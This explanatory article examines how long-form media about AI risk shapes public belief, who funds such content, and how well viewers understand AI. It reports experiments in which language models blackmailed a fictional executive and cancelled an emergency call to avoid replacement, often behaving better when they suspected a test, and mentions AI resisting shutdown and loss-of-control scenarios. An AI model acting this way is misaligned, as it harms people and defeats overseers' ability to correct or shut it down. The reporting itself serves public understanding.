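# How podcasts, long videos and clips shape public beliefs about AI risk and interpretability

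## What is being measured: belief, confidence and knowledge

Podcasts, long online videos and documentaries about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and about whether anyone understands how it works inside, reach audiences of millions. These programmes can lead people to think a catastrophe is more likely, make them surer of opinions they already held, or teach them something they could explain correctly the next day. Researchers measure these effects with different questions, and one effect can occur without the others. Few researchers have run direct experiments on long programmes about AI, so much of the evidence comes from related cases such as other science media and live talks.

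Long-form popular media means podcasts, online videos and documentaries for a general audience, usually more than about ten minutes long. One example is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who began work on it when he was about to become a father (Democracy Now!, 2026), puts his worries to AI executives, researchers and critics. It was on Netflix by September, according to the Center for Humane Technology (2026), a non-profit whose founders appear in it. Another example is WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, a 50-minute podcast episode of the radio programme *On the Media*. The YouTube video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which tells one forecast of AI's next few years as a story, has more than 10 million views, according to the non-profit 80,000 Hours.

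A clip is a short extract from a longer programme that circulates on its own. Producers often plan for shorter versions from the start. For example, 80,000 Hours runs the YouTube channel AI in Context, and its *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* (2025) lists "cutdowns" for other platforms among the routine jobs of a launch.

### AI risk and the fear of losing control

AI risk means any possible harm from AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers harms ranging from sexual deepfakes and help for cyberattackers to the concentration of power in a few firms and countries. Existential risk from AI is the far narrower possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power.

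Researchers most often discuss reaching that outcome through loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The worry arises because developers train AI systems instead of programming them by hand, and training does not always produce the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes an agent trained in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but a system that could plan far ahead, hide its actions from its overseers and resist shutdown might pursue a wrong goal with nobody able to correct it.

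Sceptics reject different links in this chain. Some hold that AI systems will never have the abilities required, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Other critics object to discussing AI in these terms at all. Roher interviewed the linguist Emily Bender for *The AI Doc*, which Muldowney and Bender (2026) call "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety" in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*.

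The laboratory evidence is compatible with both camps' views. AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and the UN panel judges that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, describes the evidence so far as being about particular component abilities. That evidence does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

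Experts' estimates of AI risk vary widely, partly because they are estimating different things. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Catastrophe covers more outcomes than extinction, and only Hubinger's estimate is for a set period. By contrast, the show notes to *Are We All Going To Die?*, an episode of the podcast Picture Me Coding, link to a headline that attributes "zero concerns" about extinction to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares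 (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. A mean that far above the median implies that a minority gave very high estimates.

### What interpretability research is for

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a trained AI model and why it gives the outputs it does. Many people are puzzled at first that this research is needed, since engineers normally know how their own products work.

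A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a long calculation that turns words into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces a score for each word that could come next. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, the training text and the procedure for correcting errors, but not the numbers that set the strength of each connection between the layers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, can run to billions or trillions. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains, nobody knows how to pick good values in advance, so the weights start at random. During training, the model predicts the next word in a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly so that the real word would have scored higher. The model can respond fluently to new text after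 what another Quanta Magazine article (2025) calls "trillions of tiny tweaks".

An engineer can look up any one of those weights and find a value such as 0.0312, but she can't tell from the number whether it helps with French grammar, arithmetic, or both and many other things. She has to find that out by experiment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

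The phrase can also mislead. Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that much is known, and that OpenAI's own staff presumably know the training details and weights that the company keeps from outsiders. Some researchers think this already amounts to understanding how the models work. Engineers can write down all of a model's arithmetic, and anyone can watch its behaviour, but how the one produces the other is still an open question. Interpretability researchers work on that question, and they have begun to explain how models represent concepts and carry out some simple tasks. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, written by AI risk campaigners for If Anyone Builds It, notes that these researchers mostly study activations, the numbers that a model computes while it handles a particular input.

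Researchers understand the arithmetic an AI model performs and the procedure used to train it, but they mostly don't understand what roles its weights took on during training. A fair quiz question about the claim "Nobody understands how AI works" therefore has to specify which of these it means.

### Three outcomes and an invented viewer

Belief is what a person takes to be true or likely. Confidence is how sure they are of a belief or estimate. Tested knowledge is how well they do on questions with right answers or when asked to explain. Kestin and Soares measured the first two at a public event at Harvard. They asked people for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and then "How confident are you in your response to the previous question?", on a five-point scale. Two people can give the same probability with different degrees of confidence, since one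 may offer 30% as a wild guess while the other holds to it after years of study.

Suppose a viewer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before watching a long documentary, rates her confidence in that figure at 2 out of 5, and scores 48% on a fifty-question quiz about how AI works. Afterwards, her estimate is 30%, her confidence is 4 out of 5, and her quiz score is 50%, a gain of one correct answer.

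A researcher who had asked only for the viewer's estimate would report that it had tripled, and readers might well suppose that the viewer had learned a lot about the danger. A researcher who had given only the quiz would conclude that the film had almost no effect. Confidence ratings alone would be the hardest to interpret, because a viewer who came away reassured, with an estimate of 1%, could also have become more confident, going from 2 to 4.

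Together, the three figures show that the viewer is more worried and much surer, but hardly better informed on the points in the quiz. Her change of view may still be reasonable. She may have learned from the film that well-qualified people fear extinction, which is a reason to revise her estimate, and a quiz about neural networks would miss this. But the figures do not support the idea that she revised it because she now understands the technology better.

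Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance. To check the invented viewer's calibration, a researcher would ask how confident she was in each quiz answer. Suppose her confidence averaged 60% before the film, when she got 48% of the answers right, and 80% after it, when she got 50% right. Her calibration got worse although her score rose, because the gap between her confidence and her accuracy grew from 12 points to 30. The researcher could not do this with her estimate of catastrophe, because nobody can yet mark it right or wrong and there is no set of similar cases to score it against.

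People's reports of what they understand are a poor substitute for a test. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. Their average score was 48%, while random guessing would average 50%. The 59% and 48% can't be compared directly because the first is a share of people and the second is a test score. But daily users were more likely than respondents overall to say they understood the basics (82%), and their average score was only 49%. This gap between perceived understanding and tested knowledge is closely related to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one can explain how something works in more detail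 than one can.

### What each kind of study can show

Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, said of those daily users that AI use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". She may be right, but the figures show a correlation in a survey, and they fit the reverse explanation equally well, that people who are already comfortable with technology take up AI sooner.

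This difficulty is worse with media, because people choose what they watch. Imagine a town of 1,000 people and a video about AI risk that changes nobody's mind. Two hundred residents already worry about AI, and half of them watch it. Of the other 800, one in ten watches. The video then has 180 viewers, of whom 100, or 56%, are worried. Among the 820 who didn't watch, 100 are worried, or 12%. A pollster would find a gap of more than 40 points between viewers and non-viewers, none of it caused by the video. Researchers can narrow such gaps by comparing people of the same age, education and politics. But they can adjust only for what they asked about, and surveys seldom record how worried or curious people were before watching.

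Platforms also influence who sees a video. 80,000 Hours noticed that the share of people who clicked on its first video rose over time. It took this to mean that YouTube had found viewers who liked the video more than the initial audience did, many of whom had come from the organisation's newsletter. Viewers then decide how much to watch. The video's first 8.9 million views totalled 1.4 million hours, or about nine and a half minutes each, and the average view covered 29% of its length. A survey question such as "Have you seen it?" does not distinguish people who left after two minutes from those who stayed to the end.

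A pre/post study asks the same people the same questions before and after exposure. Each person serves as their own baseline, but there is often no comparison group. The Harvard study used this design at a live event, which may not affect people as a podcast or film does. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and questions to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked theirs. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys, which measured belief and confidence but not knowledge. Respondents' mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5.

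The event probably did change these people's answers, since little else can have happened to them in an hour. It is harder to say whether it changed their convictions as much. They had just heard one of the two people who ran the study argue for one answer, and Kestin and Soares raise the possibility of social pressure, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose among seven bands, so this was a move of one band, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with "extinction" in its title. Its mean estimate before the talk was about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023, although the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may account for some of the difference. The study cannot show how the same talk would affect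 people who would never have gone to it.

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by lot what each person watches. They might assign 500 people to an AI documentary and 500 to a nature film of the same length. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start in worry, schooling and curiosity, and in traits nobody measured. If their answers differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the films caused the difference. The method is limited because some people assigned to the documentary would have switched it off at home, researchers often question participants straight afterwards, and the result depends on what the comparison group watched.

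Producers already use a version of this to attract viewers. YouTube lets them test alternative titles and thumbnails on different viewers, and 80,000 Hours calls its repeated use of the feature crucial to its first video's success. But the same team writes that it lacks good data on who is watching "or whether it changes behavior".

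## Who makes and pays for AI risk content, and whom it reaches

Non-profits fund many videos about AI risk through grants or sponsorships. The creator picks the story and title, and a platform such as YouTube keeps showing the video to more people as long as enough of them click.

The 80,000 Hours team behind AI in Context spent about nine weeks on its first long video and eleven on its second. Finding an idea can take up to three weeks, and writing the script can take another three or four. Filming takes about three days and editing about a month. A single round of feedback on a draft can produce more than 200 comments. The team looks for stories that can help explain technical points, because it thinks a story keeps people watching. Technical advisers approve the video before launch, and the team keeps changing titles and thumbnails for weeks afterwards.

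### Funders and the creators they recruit

For a decade, technology donors who feared an AI catastrophe spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Groups in the same movement now pay people with large online followings to reach the general public.

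ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew far more views by paying established creators than by posting on its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million. The figures don't include what ControlAI paid, so they don't show which approach was better value.

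The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a programme for creators called the *Digital Media Accelerator* in 2025 and has funded 30 projects since. The application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The institute makes its opinions clear to applicants on the programme's web page, which describes AI companies as "recklessly racing unchecked" towards systems they have no way to control.

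The Frame Fellowship both trains and supports creators. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its organisers describe choosing 11 people from more than 150 applicants for an eight-week residential course in San Francisco in early 2026. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the course to AI's effects on society, which could mean job automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work and jobs on TikTok, where she estimates that about 70% of her audience are women. By the organisers' count, the group made more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 each. *Meet the fellows* introduces the 14 creators Frame has since picked for a second round.

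After the first course, 60% of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. ControlAI was also a partner in the course, according to one fellow's appeal for living costs on the funding site Manifund. A creator can therefore learn the subject from a small group of organisations and then earn a living from them. This gives newcomers a financial reason to stay close to the funders' concerns, but it doesn't make their worry insincere, since people who already worry about AI are the most likely to apply.

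Creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Green, whose channel carried the ControlAI episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has also run unsponsored interviews with critics of AI companies' hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some videos these groups support cover existing systems that behaved unexpectedly or how researchers measure AI progress, and never mention extinction.

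### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He told creators at a Frame event in Berkeley that his video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

The new word has a basis in the experiment, but nobody was in danger. The law professor Peter Salib describes the set-up in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). Anthropic's researchers had 16 language models handle email for a simulated company. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. Five leading models, each from a different company, tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs.

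In a more extreme scenario, Kyle became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

Salib also uses the word "murder", so Spartz did not invent the charge. But Kyle was fictional, and the researchers had built the scenarios to leave the models few options. For example, some versions of the blackmail test included emails showing that colleagues had tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib thinks that without those emails, many of the models would have tried persuasion first. He also thinks the models may have recognised the server-room story as a test. That isn't necessarily reassuring, because models that suspected a test behaved better than those that didn't.

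Spartz's team published a list of references for the script, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. Even that milder title is wrong, because the target was a fictional executive, not a researcher. Sixteen seconds in, the narrator says that an AI "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee", and the list gives a Newsweek article as the source. At 39 seconds he calls the episode an "experimental sting operation". Later he names "Claude Sonnet" as one of the most murderous models without saying which version, although one version of Sonnet was the only model that never cancelled the call.

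The script also includes facts that make the result less stark. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it classified the situation as real, but in only 6.5% where it classified it as a test. The narrator gives that comparison almost ten minutes into the video. Spartz has estimated that people watch 30% to 35% of his videos on average, so many viewers probably left before hearing it, and people who scrolled past saw only the title.

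The change of title may not explain all of the video's success. Spartz was describing one video before and after the change, and YouTube may also have found a more interested audience for it over time, as 80,000 Hours believes happened with its own.

### Sceptics, laboratories and political advertisers

People who reject the case for existential risk also make long programmes. Emily Bender, the linguist who criticised *The AI Doc* after appearing in it, co-hosts *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast that critiques inflated claims about AI, including both promises from companies and predictions of doom.

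AI companies contribute to the genre even when they don't pay for it. Their executives gave interviews for *The AI Doc*, and their research gives creators material. Speakers at the Berkeley event advised fellows to find video ideas in research papers, including papers from the companies that the speakers want governments to regulate. For example, Anthropic designed and published the Kyle experiment, and Spartz turned it into a warning about AI companies. The companies also make their own videos, and one reader of a cost-effectiveness study proposed using Anthropic's videos as the standard for judging independent creators.

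Political advertisers have far more money than the creator programmes. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). By October it had announced $100 million. Its non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's programme would take more than eight years to spend $10 million. Meta put a further $65 million into two super PACs of its own, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

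Build American AI's advertisements argue for national rules instead of separate state laws. Some asked viewers to leave their contact details to help the American industry "beat China". Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found from Google and Meta data that these sign-up advertisements had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and received 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026. The advertisements appear to be the main source of a list of more than 500,000 people whom the group calls grassroots supporters, which would mean that each name cost about a dollar.

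Money from an AI company also supports the opposing campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a donor to Public First, a rival network that favours tighter regulation. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in New York. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs then lost in November. Too many other things affect an election for that result to show how much influence the advertisements had, but heavy spending clearly didn't guarantee success.

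### What viewers can find out about sponsors

How much a viewer can learn about who paid depends on the kind of organization that spent the money. Super PACs report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, and Sledge used those records. Build American AI is a type of non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Election records show that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, but Transformer could not establish whether any AI company or executive had given to it directly. Public First Action, on the other side, had named only one donor, Anthropic.

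Creators and their sponsors have been fairly open with reporters. ControlAI gave out the figures for its collaborations, and Green commented on his. But this doesn't show how prominently creators disclose sponsors to viewers in each video. Training is even harder to disclose. A creator who spent February in Frame's programme and publishes an unpaid video in May has no sponsor to declare, though some viewers would want to know about the training.

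Journalists who cover the subject have similar ties. According to the article on ControlAI and Frame, The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Transformer's publisher runs the Tarbell Fellowship, which pays for journalists to cover AI at major newsrooms. The outlet acknowledges this in *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a report on another training camp for AI safety influencers. Technology donors fund the fellowship, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The fellowship's director told the Examiner that funders have no say over what the fellows write.

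### Who watches, and for how long

The trailer for *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube by the spring of 2026. This measures interest in the film, but not how many people saw it in a cinema or on Netflix, because the trailer is an advertisement and one person can watch it several times.

Creators published some of the detail behind such totals during an argument about money. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch posted *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to compare charitable causes by their results. GiveWell ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, and Abramovitch wanted to rank AI safety channels in a similar way. Several of the creators he ranked replied with their own data.

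Michael Trazzi, who makes podcasts and clips as The Inside View, reported that his most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people, or 15.5%, watched all of it, and 11,000 began following him. On YouTube, people watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. Some podcasters buy views by advertising their episodes. Trazzi suspects this when an episode has 20,000 views and only 50 likes, because he estimates that the normal ratio of likes to views is 20 to 40 times higher.

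Creators know less about who their viewers are. Trazzi's figures show a TikTok audience that is older than one might expect, with 61% over 35. A third of the audience is in the United States. For his ranking, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them first named Robert Miles, who has been making videos explaining the subject for about ten years. But Abramovitch had met most of the 50 at two social gatherings in San Francisco, which he accepts skewed the answers, so his poll shows what people close to the AI safety movement watch.

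### The price of a minute's attention

Abramovitch worked with Austin Chen, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship and works at Manifund, which has raised money for AI safety videos. Chen states that interest at the start of Chen and Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), the newsletter version of the post. Their formula is:

**Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost**

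The first three terms give the total minutes watched. Qa is the value of the audience, which is 1 for a random person in the world. It is higher for people with more influence, and Abramovitch suggests that it might reach a billion for an audience of only the American president. Qf is how well the video gets an important message across, relative to an average video by Miles. If an evaluator would trade one minute of a Miles video for four minutes of another video, the other video's Qf is a quarter. Qm ranges from 1, for exactly the message the evaluator wants to spread, to −1, for its opposite.

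A forum member applied the first part of the formula to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligent AI, which had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of the film, total viewing time was 507,000 × 27 ÷ 3 = 4,563,000 minutes. The film's true cost is unknown, but dividing by the $20,000 prize it won gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the film had cost $60,000, including Shepherd's own time, the result would be about 76.

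The weights make a much bigger difference. The table takes the combined weights that Abramovitch gave to other channels, as Trazzi's comments report or imply them, and applies them to *Writing Doom*.

| Weights borrowed from | Qa × Qf × Qm | Result for *Writing Doom* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 228 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 0.1 | 23 |
| Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast | 2.4 | 548 |
| Robert Miles | 12 | 2,738 |

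The highest result is 120 times the lowest, even though the film, its audience and its assumed cost are the same in every row. Trazzi objected to his scores and proposed a weight of 1 for his clips, ten times the weight Abramovitch had given them. Abramovitch replied that the weights were subjective and invited readers to use their own.

The weights also reflect a campaigner's goals. Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, because the student might go into AI safety research. An evaluator who wants AI development to slow down would give a sceptical podcast a negative Qm, so every extra minute of listening would count as harm, even if the podcast was right. The formula has no term for accuracy, though Trazzi had included accuracy in a scoring sheet of his own.

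Some of the basic data also proved unreliable. Abramovitch had estimated that Trazzi's TikTok clips got 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, and Trazzi's own viewing data raised this to 160. Miles calculated that the post had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, partly because it left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. Another reason for the gap was that Miles counted the roughly $300,000 he had received in grants as his costs, while Abramovitch had used $1 million to include the value of unpaid work.

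The figures for AI in Context are more reliable because 80,000 Hours had its own records of spending and viewing. The first video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched, which is more than 500 unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and the video got 8.9 million. The same team's second video, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, cost about $174,000 and got 2.7 million views. It cost 39 cents per hour watched, more than three times as much as the first.

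### Does watching time measure anything that matters?

Several forum members objected to treating minutes watched as a result. One compared it to counting bed nets handed out instead of malaria cases prevented. Another pointed out that YouTube's figures cannot show whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds.

Abramovitch largely agreed. He wrote that funders want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments, and that minutes watched are an imperfect proxy for these. He defended the measure by arguing that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less. Spartz added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video, which he took as evidence that makers of short videos have little influence over their audiences. But advertising rates reflect how likely viewers are to buy something, not whether they now believe that AI is dangerous.

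Other critics accepted minutes as a rough guide but doubted that every minute counts equally. A person's first minute on a new subject probably matters more than the hundredth. Abramovitch thought this effect was too small to invalidate the formula, but his own preferences suggest it is sizeable. He was "pretty sure" that he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes, but was unsure once the smaller audience fell to 4 million. Those numbers imply that an hour-long view is worth between 17 and 25 two-minute views, compared with 30 under the formula. The choice of unit can also change how the channels rank. When one forum member ranked them by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217 and AI in Context came second with 36.

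An alternative is to count what viewers do afterwards. A video on the small channel Siliconversations urged people to email their political representatives about AI, and Trazzi reported that it produced about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. He had heard from ControlAI staff that their collaboration with a much larger channel led to fewer emails. By the same calculation, Build American AI got one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views of its advertisements. Neither count shows what people believe. Sending a ready-made email or filling in a form takes seconds, and many of those who did so may already have held the same opinion.

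The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works mainly through newspapers and magazines, has tried to measure directly how many people change their minds. Its founder told the forum that in its surveys an average of 22% of people changed their view of whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or video, and that the change lasted. He estimated from this that the group had persuaded about 1.8 million people. The estimate assumes that ordinary readers respond as survey participants do, and it relies mostly on circulation figures, which he said might be too high.

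Producers have no agreed way to measure influence from attention. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website. Even so, viewer-minutes soon became a selling point. Mox, a San Francisco venue linked to Manifund, advertised a creator fellowship as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", based on an estimate that each dollar bought 120 minutes of viewing. The leader of Frame has since sought up to $55,000 through Manifund for about 275 videos by 100 creators, promising 1,000 views for every $4 or $5.

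## The illusion of explanatory depth and how it is tested

People often feel able to explain how something works until they have to do it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Other researchers have since used Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to study what people think they know about mental disorders, history and political policies. Someone who has watched a video about AI may similarly feel that she understands the technology until she has to explain it.

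### Rating, explaining and rating again

In the version that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants rated 48 items and explained four of them. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of each item, such as a zipper or a can opener.
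3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four items, showing how each step caused the next.
4. They rated their understanding of those items again.
5. They answered a question that they could get right only by understanding the mechanism.
6. They read an expert's explanation and gave a further rating.

Someone might rate her understanding of a zipper as a 5, then write that the slider pulls the two rows of teeth together and they lock. But she can't say why the teeth hold when she tugs at the fabric, or why the same slider opens them on the way down. The full explanation is that each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other, and the slider brings the rows together at an angle that lets each bump slip into a hollow. On the way down, a wedge inside the slider forces the rows apart. A suitable question for the fifth step would be why a zipper with a worn slider closes and then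 comes open behind the slider. The answer is that the slider no longer presses the rows together tightly enough for the teeth to catch.

She might now lower her rating from 5 to 3. Nobody has taught her anything between the two ratings, so the most likely cause is her attempt to explain. Her rating after she reads the expert's explanation could also reflect what she learned from it.

In a passage quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, Rozenblit and Keil report that warning participants about the test in advance made the drop in ratings smaller but did not remove it. Careless first ratings, from people who don't expect to have to justify them, may therefore explain only part of the drop.

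The average drop in self-rated understanding in later studies is modest. Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, had 74 American undergraduates rate their understanding of twelve household devices, and the mean rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, found a fall from 3.59 to 3.03 among 99 people recruited online, who explained either devices or mental disorders. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three studies with 607 participants in total.

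Simply thinking about a subject does not have the same effect. In a second experiment, Zeveney and Marsh asked 50 people to explain eight mental disorders and another 50 to list as many characteristics of each as they could. The mean rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained, but barely changed among those who made lists (2.97 to 3.02). Someone who has watched a documentary about AI and can name "neural network", "training data" and "black box" has done something closer to listing than explaining, and could do it well without discovering that she can't connect the terms.

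### Why devices are different from recipes and capitals

*Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that in the 2002 studies, the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and stories. People who thought they knew how to cook pasta generally still thought so after describing it. This counts against the idea that people overrate themselves at everything.

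*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), a study of AI discussed below, lists the four reasons Rozenblit and Keil proposed for the difference. One is that an explanation has no obvious end. Someone trying to name the capital of Peru knows at once whether she has an answer, but every part of a machine has parts of its own, so someone explaining it can stop at any level and feel finished. Another is that people get little practice at explaining. They often retell films and follow recipes, but rarely have to explain how a lock works.

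People also overestimate their understanding because they mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing what the parts do. The last reason is that a person holding a zipper can work out much of how it works by looking at it, and may mistake this for something she remembers.

The contrast with stories is now less certain, because Meyers, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, found the illusion for familiar film plots. The finding comes from *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis based on six experiments and a reanalysis of existing data. Like Rozenblit and Keil, Meyers found no illusion for common procedures. Viewers may therefore misjudge their grasp of a documentary's story as well as its technical parts.

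AI also differs from a zipper because experts only partly understand it. The nearest comparison is Zeveney and Marsh's work on mental disorders, which participants recognised as less well understood by society than devices. Participants initially rated their own understanding lower for disorders than for devices, but after explaining, the two sets of ratings no longer differed significantly. The illusion was smaller for disorders but still present. Participants who thought society understood a subject better also tended to rate their own understanding higher, which fits the suggestion that people partly confuse experts' knowledge with their own. If the same holds for AI, viewers who hear that nobody understands it might rate their own understanding lower at first but still overestimate it.

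### How does a chatbot produce an answer?

Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, applied a shortened version of the procedure to ChatGPT in spring 2023. Their 170 participants were mostly university students, and none were majoring in computer science. On average, they rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works at 4.17 out of 7. The researchers then asked 80 of them to describe how it generates a response, from the first step to the last, "with no gaps".

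Suppose one student has given herself a 5. She writes that ChatGPT has read most of the internet, and that it answers a question by looking for patterns, working out the most likely next word, and repeating this until the answer is complete. Most of that is roughly right, but it doesn't explain how the chatbot works out which word is most likely to come after "The capital of Australia is".

The phrase "has read most of the internet" leaves out that training adjusted the model's weights. The model does not look through the original pages when it answers, although many chatbots can search the web. "Looks for patterns" leaves nearly the whole calculation unexplained, from turning the sentence into numbers to scoring every word that could come next.

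Her phrase "the most likely next word" leaves out another step. A program converts the scores into probabilities and usually makes a partly random choice among the likelier words. It adds the chosen word to the text and runs the calculation again. A good way to test whether she knows this would be to ask why the same question, typed twice, can get differently worded answers. If her account were right, the answers should be identical, because the most likely word would be the same both times.

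She also hasn't explained why the chatbot answers questions at all. Online text often has one question after another, as in an exam paper, so a model trained only to continue text might reply with more questions. Developers train the chatbot further on examples and ratings of good replies to make it behave like an assistant.

An engineer could fill all of those gaps, but even she could not tell by reading the weights why "Canberra" gets a higher score than "Sydney", a larger and more famous city. The answer "because it learned the pattern" only restates the question. Interpretability research on that model might give her only part of the explanation.

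The illusion of explanatory depth is harder to test for AI than for zippers. An expert can explain a zipper completely, and a marker can check a participant's explanation against that. For a chatbot, the marker would need to separate the steps engineers understand from those they don't. A student who writes "and nobody knows what happens in the middle" is largely right about the roles of the weights, but she may be using the same sentence to cover the random choice of words, which engineers do understand.

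"How does this work?" can be a request for the mechanism or for instructions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person connecting a phone to a wireless speaker, who wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, someone who is good at getting useful answers from a chatbot may rate that skill when a survey asks how well she understands chatbots. This could be one reason the daily users in the Rutgers survey felt so much better informed than their scores suggested.

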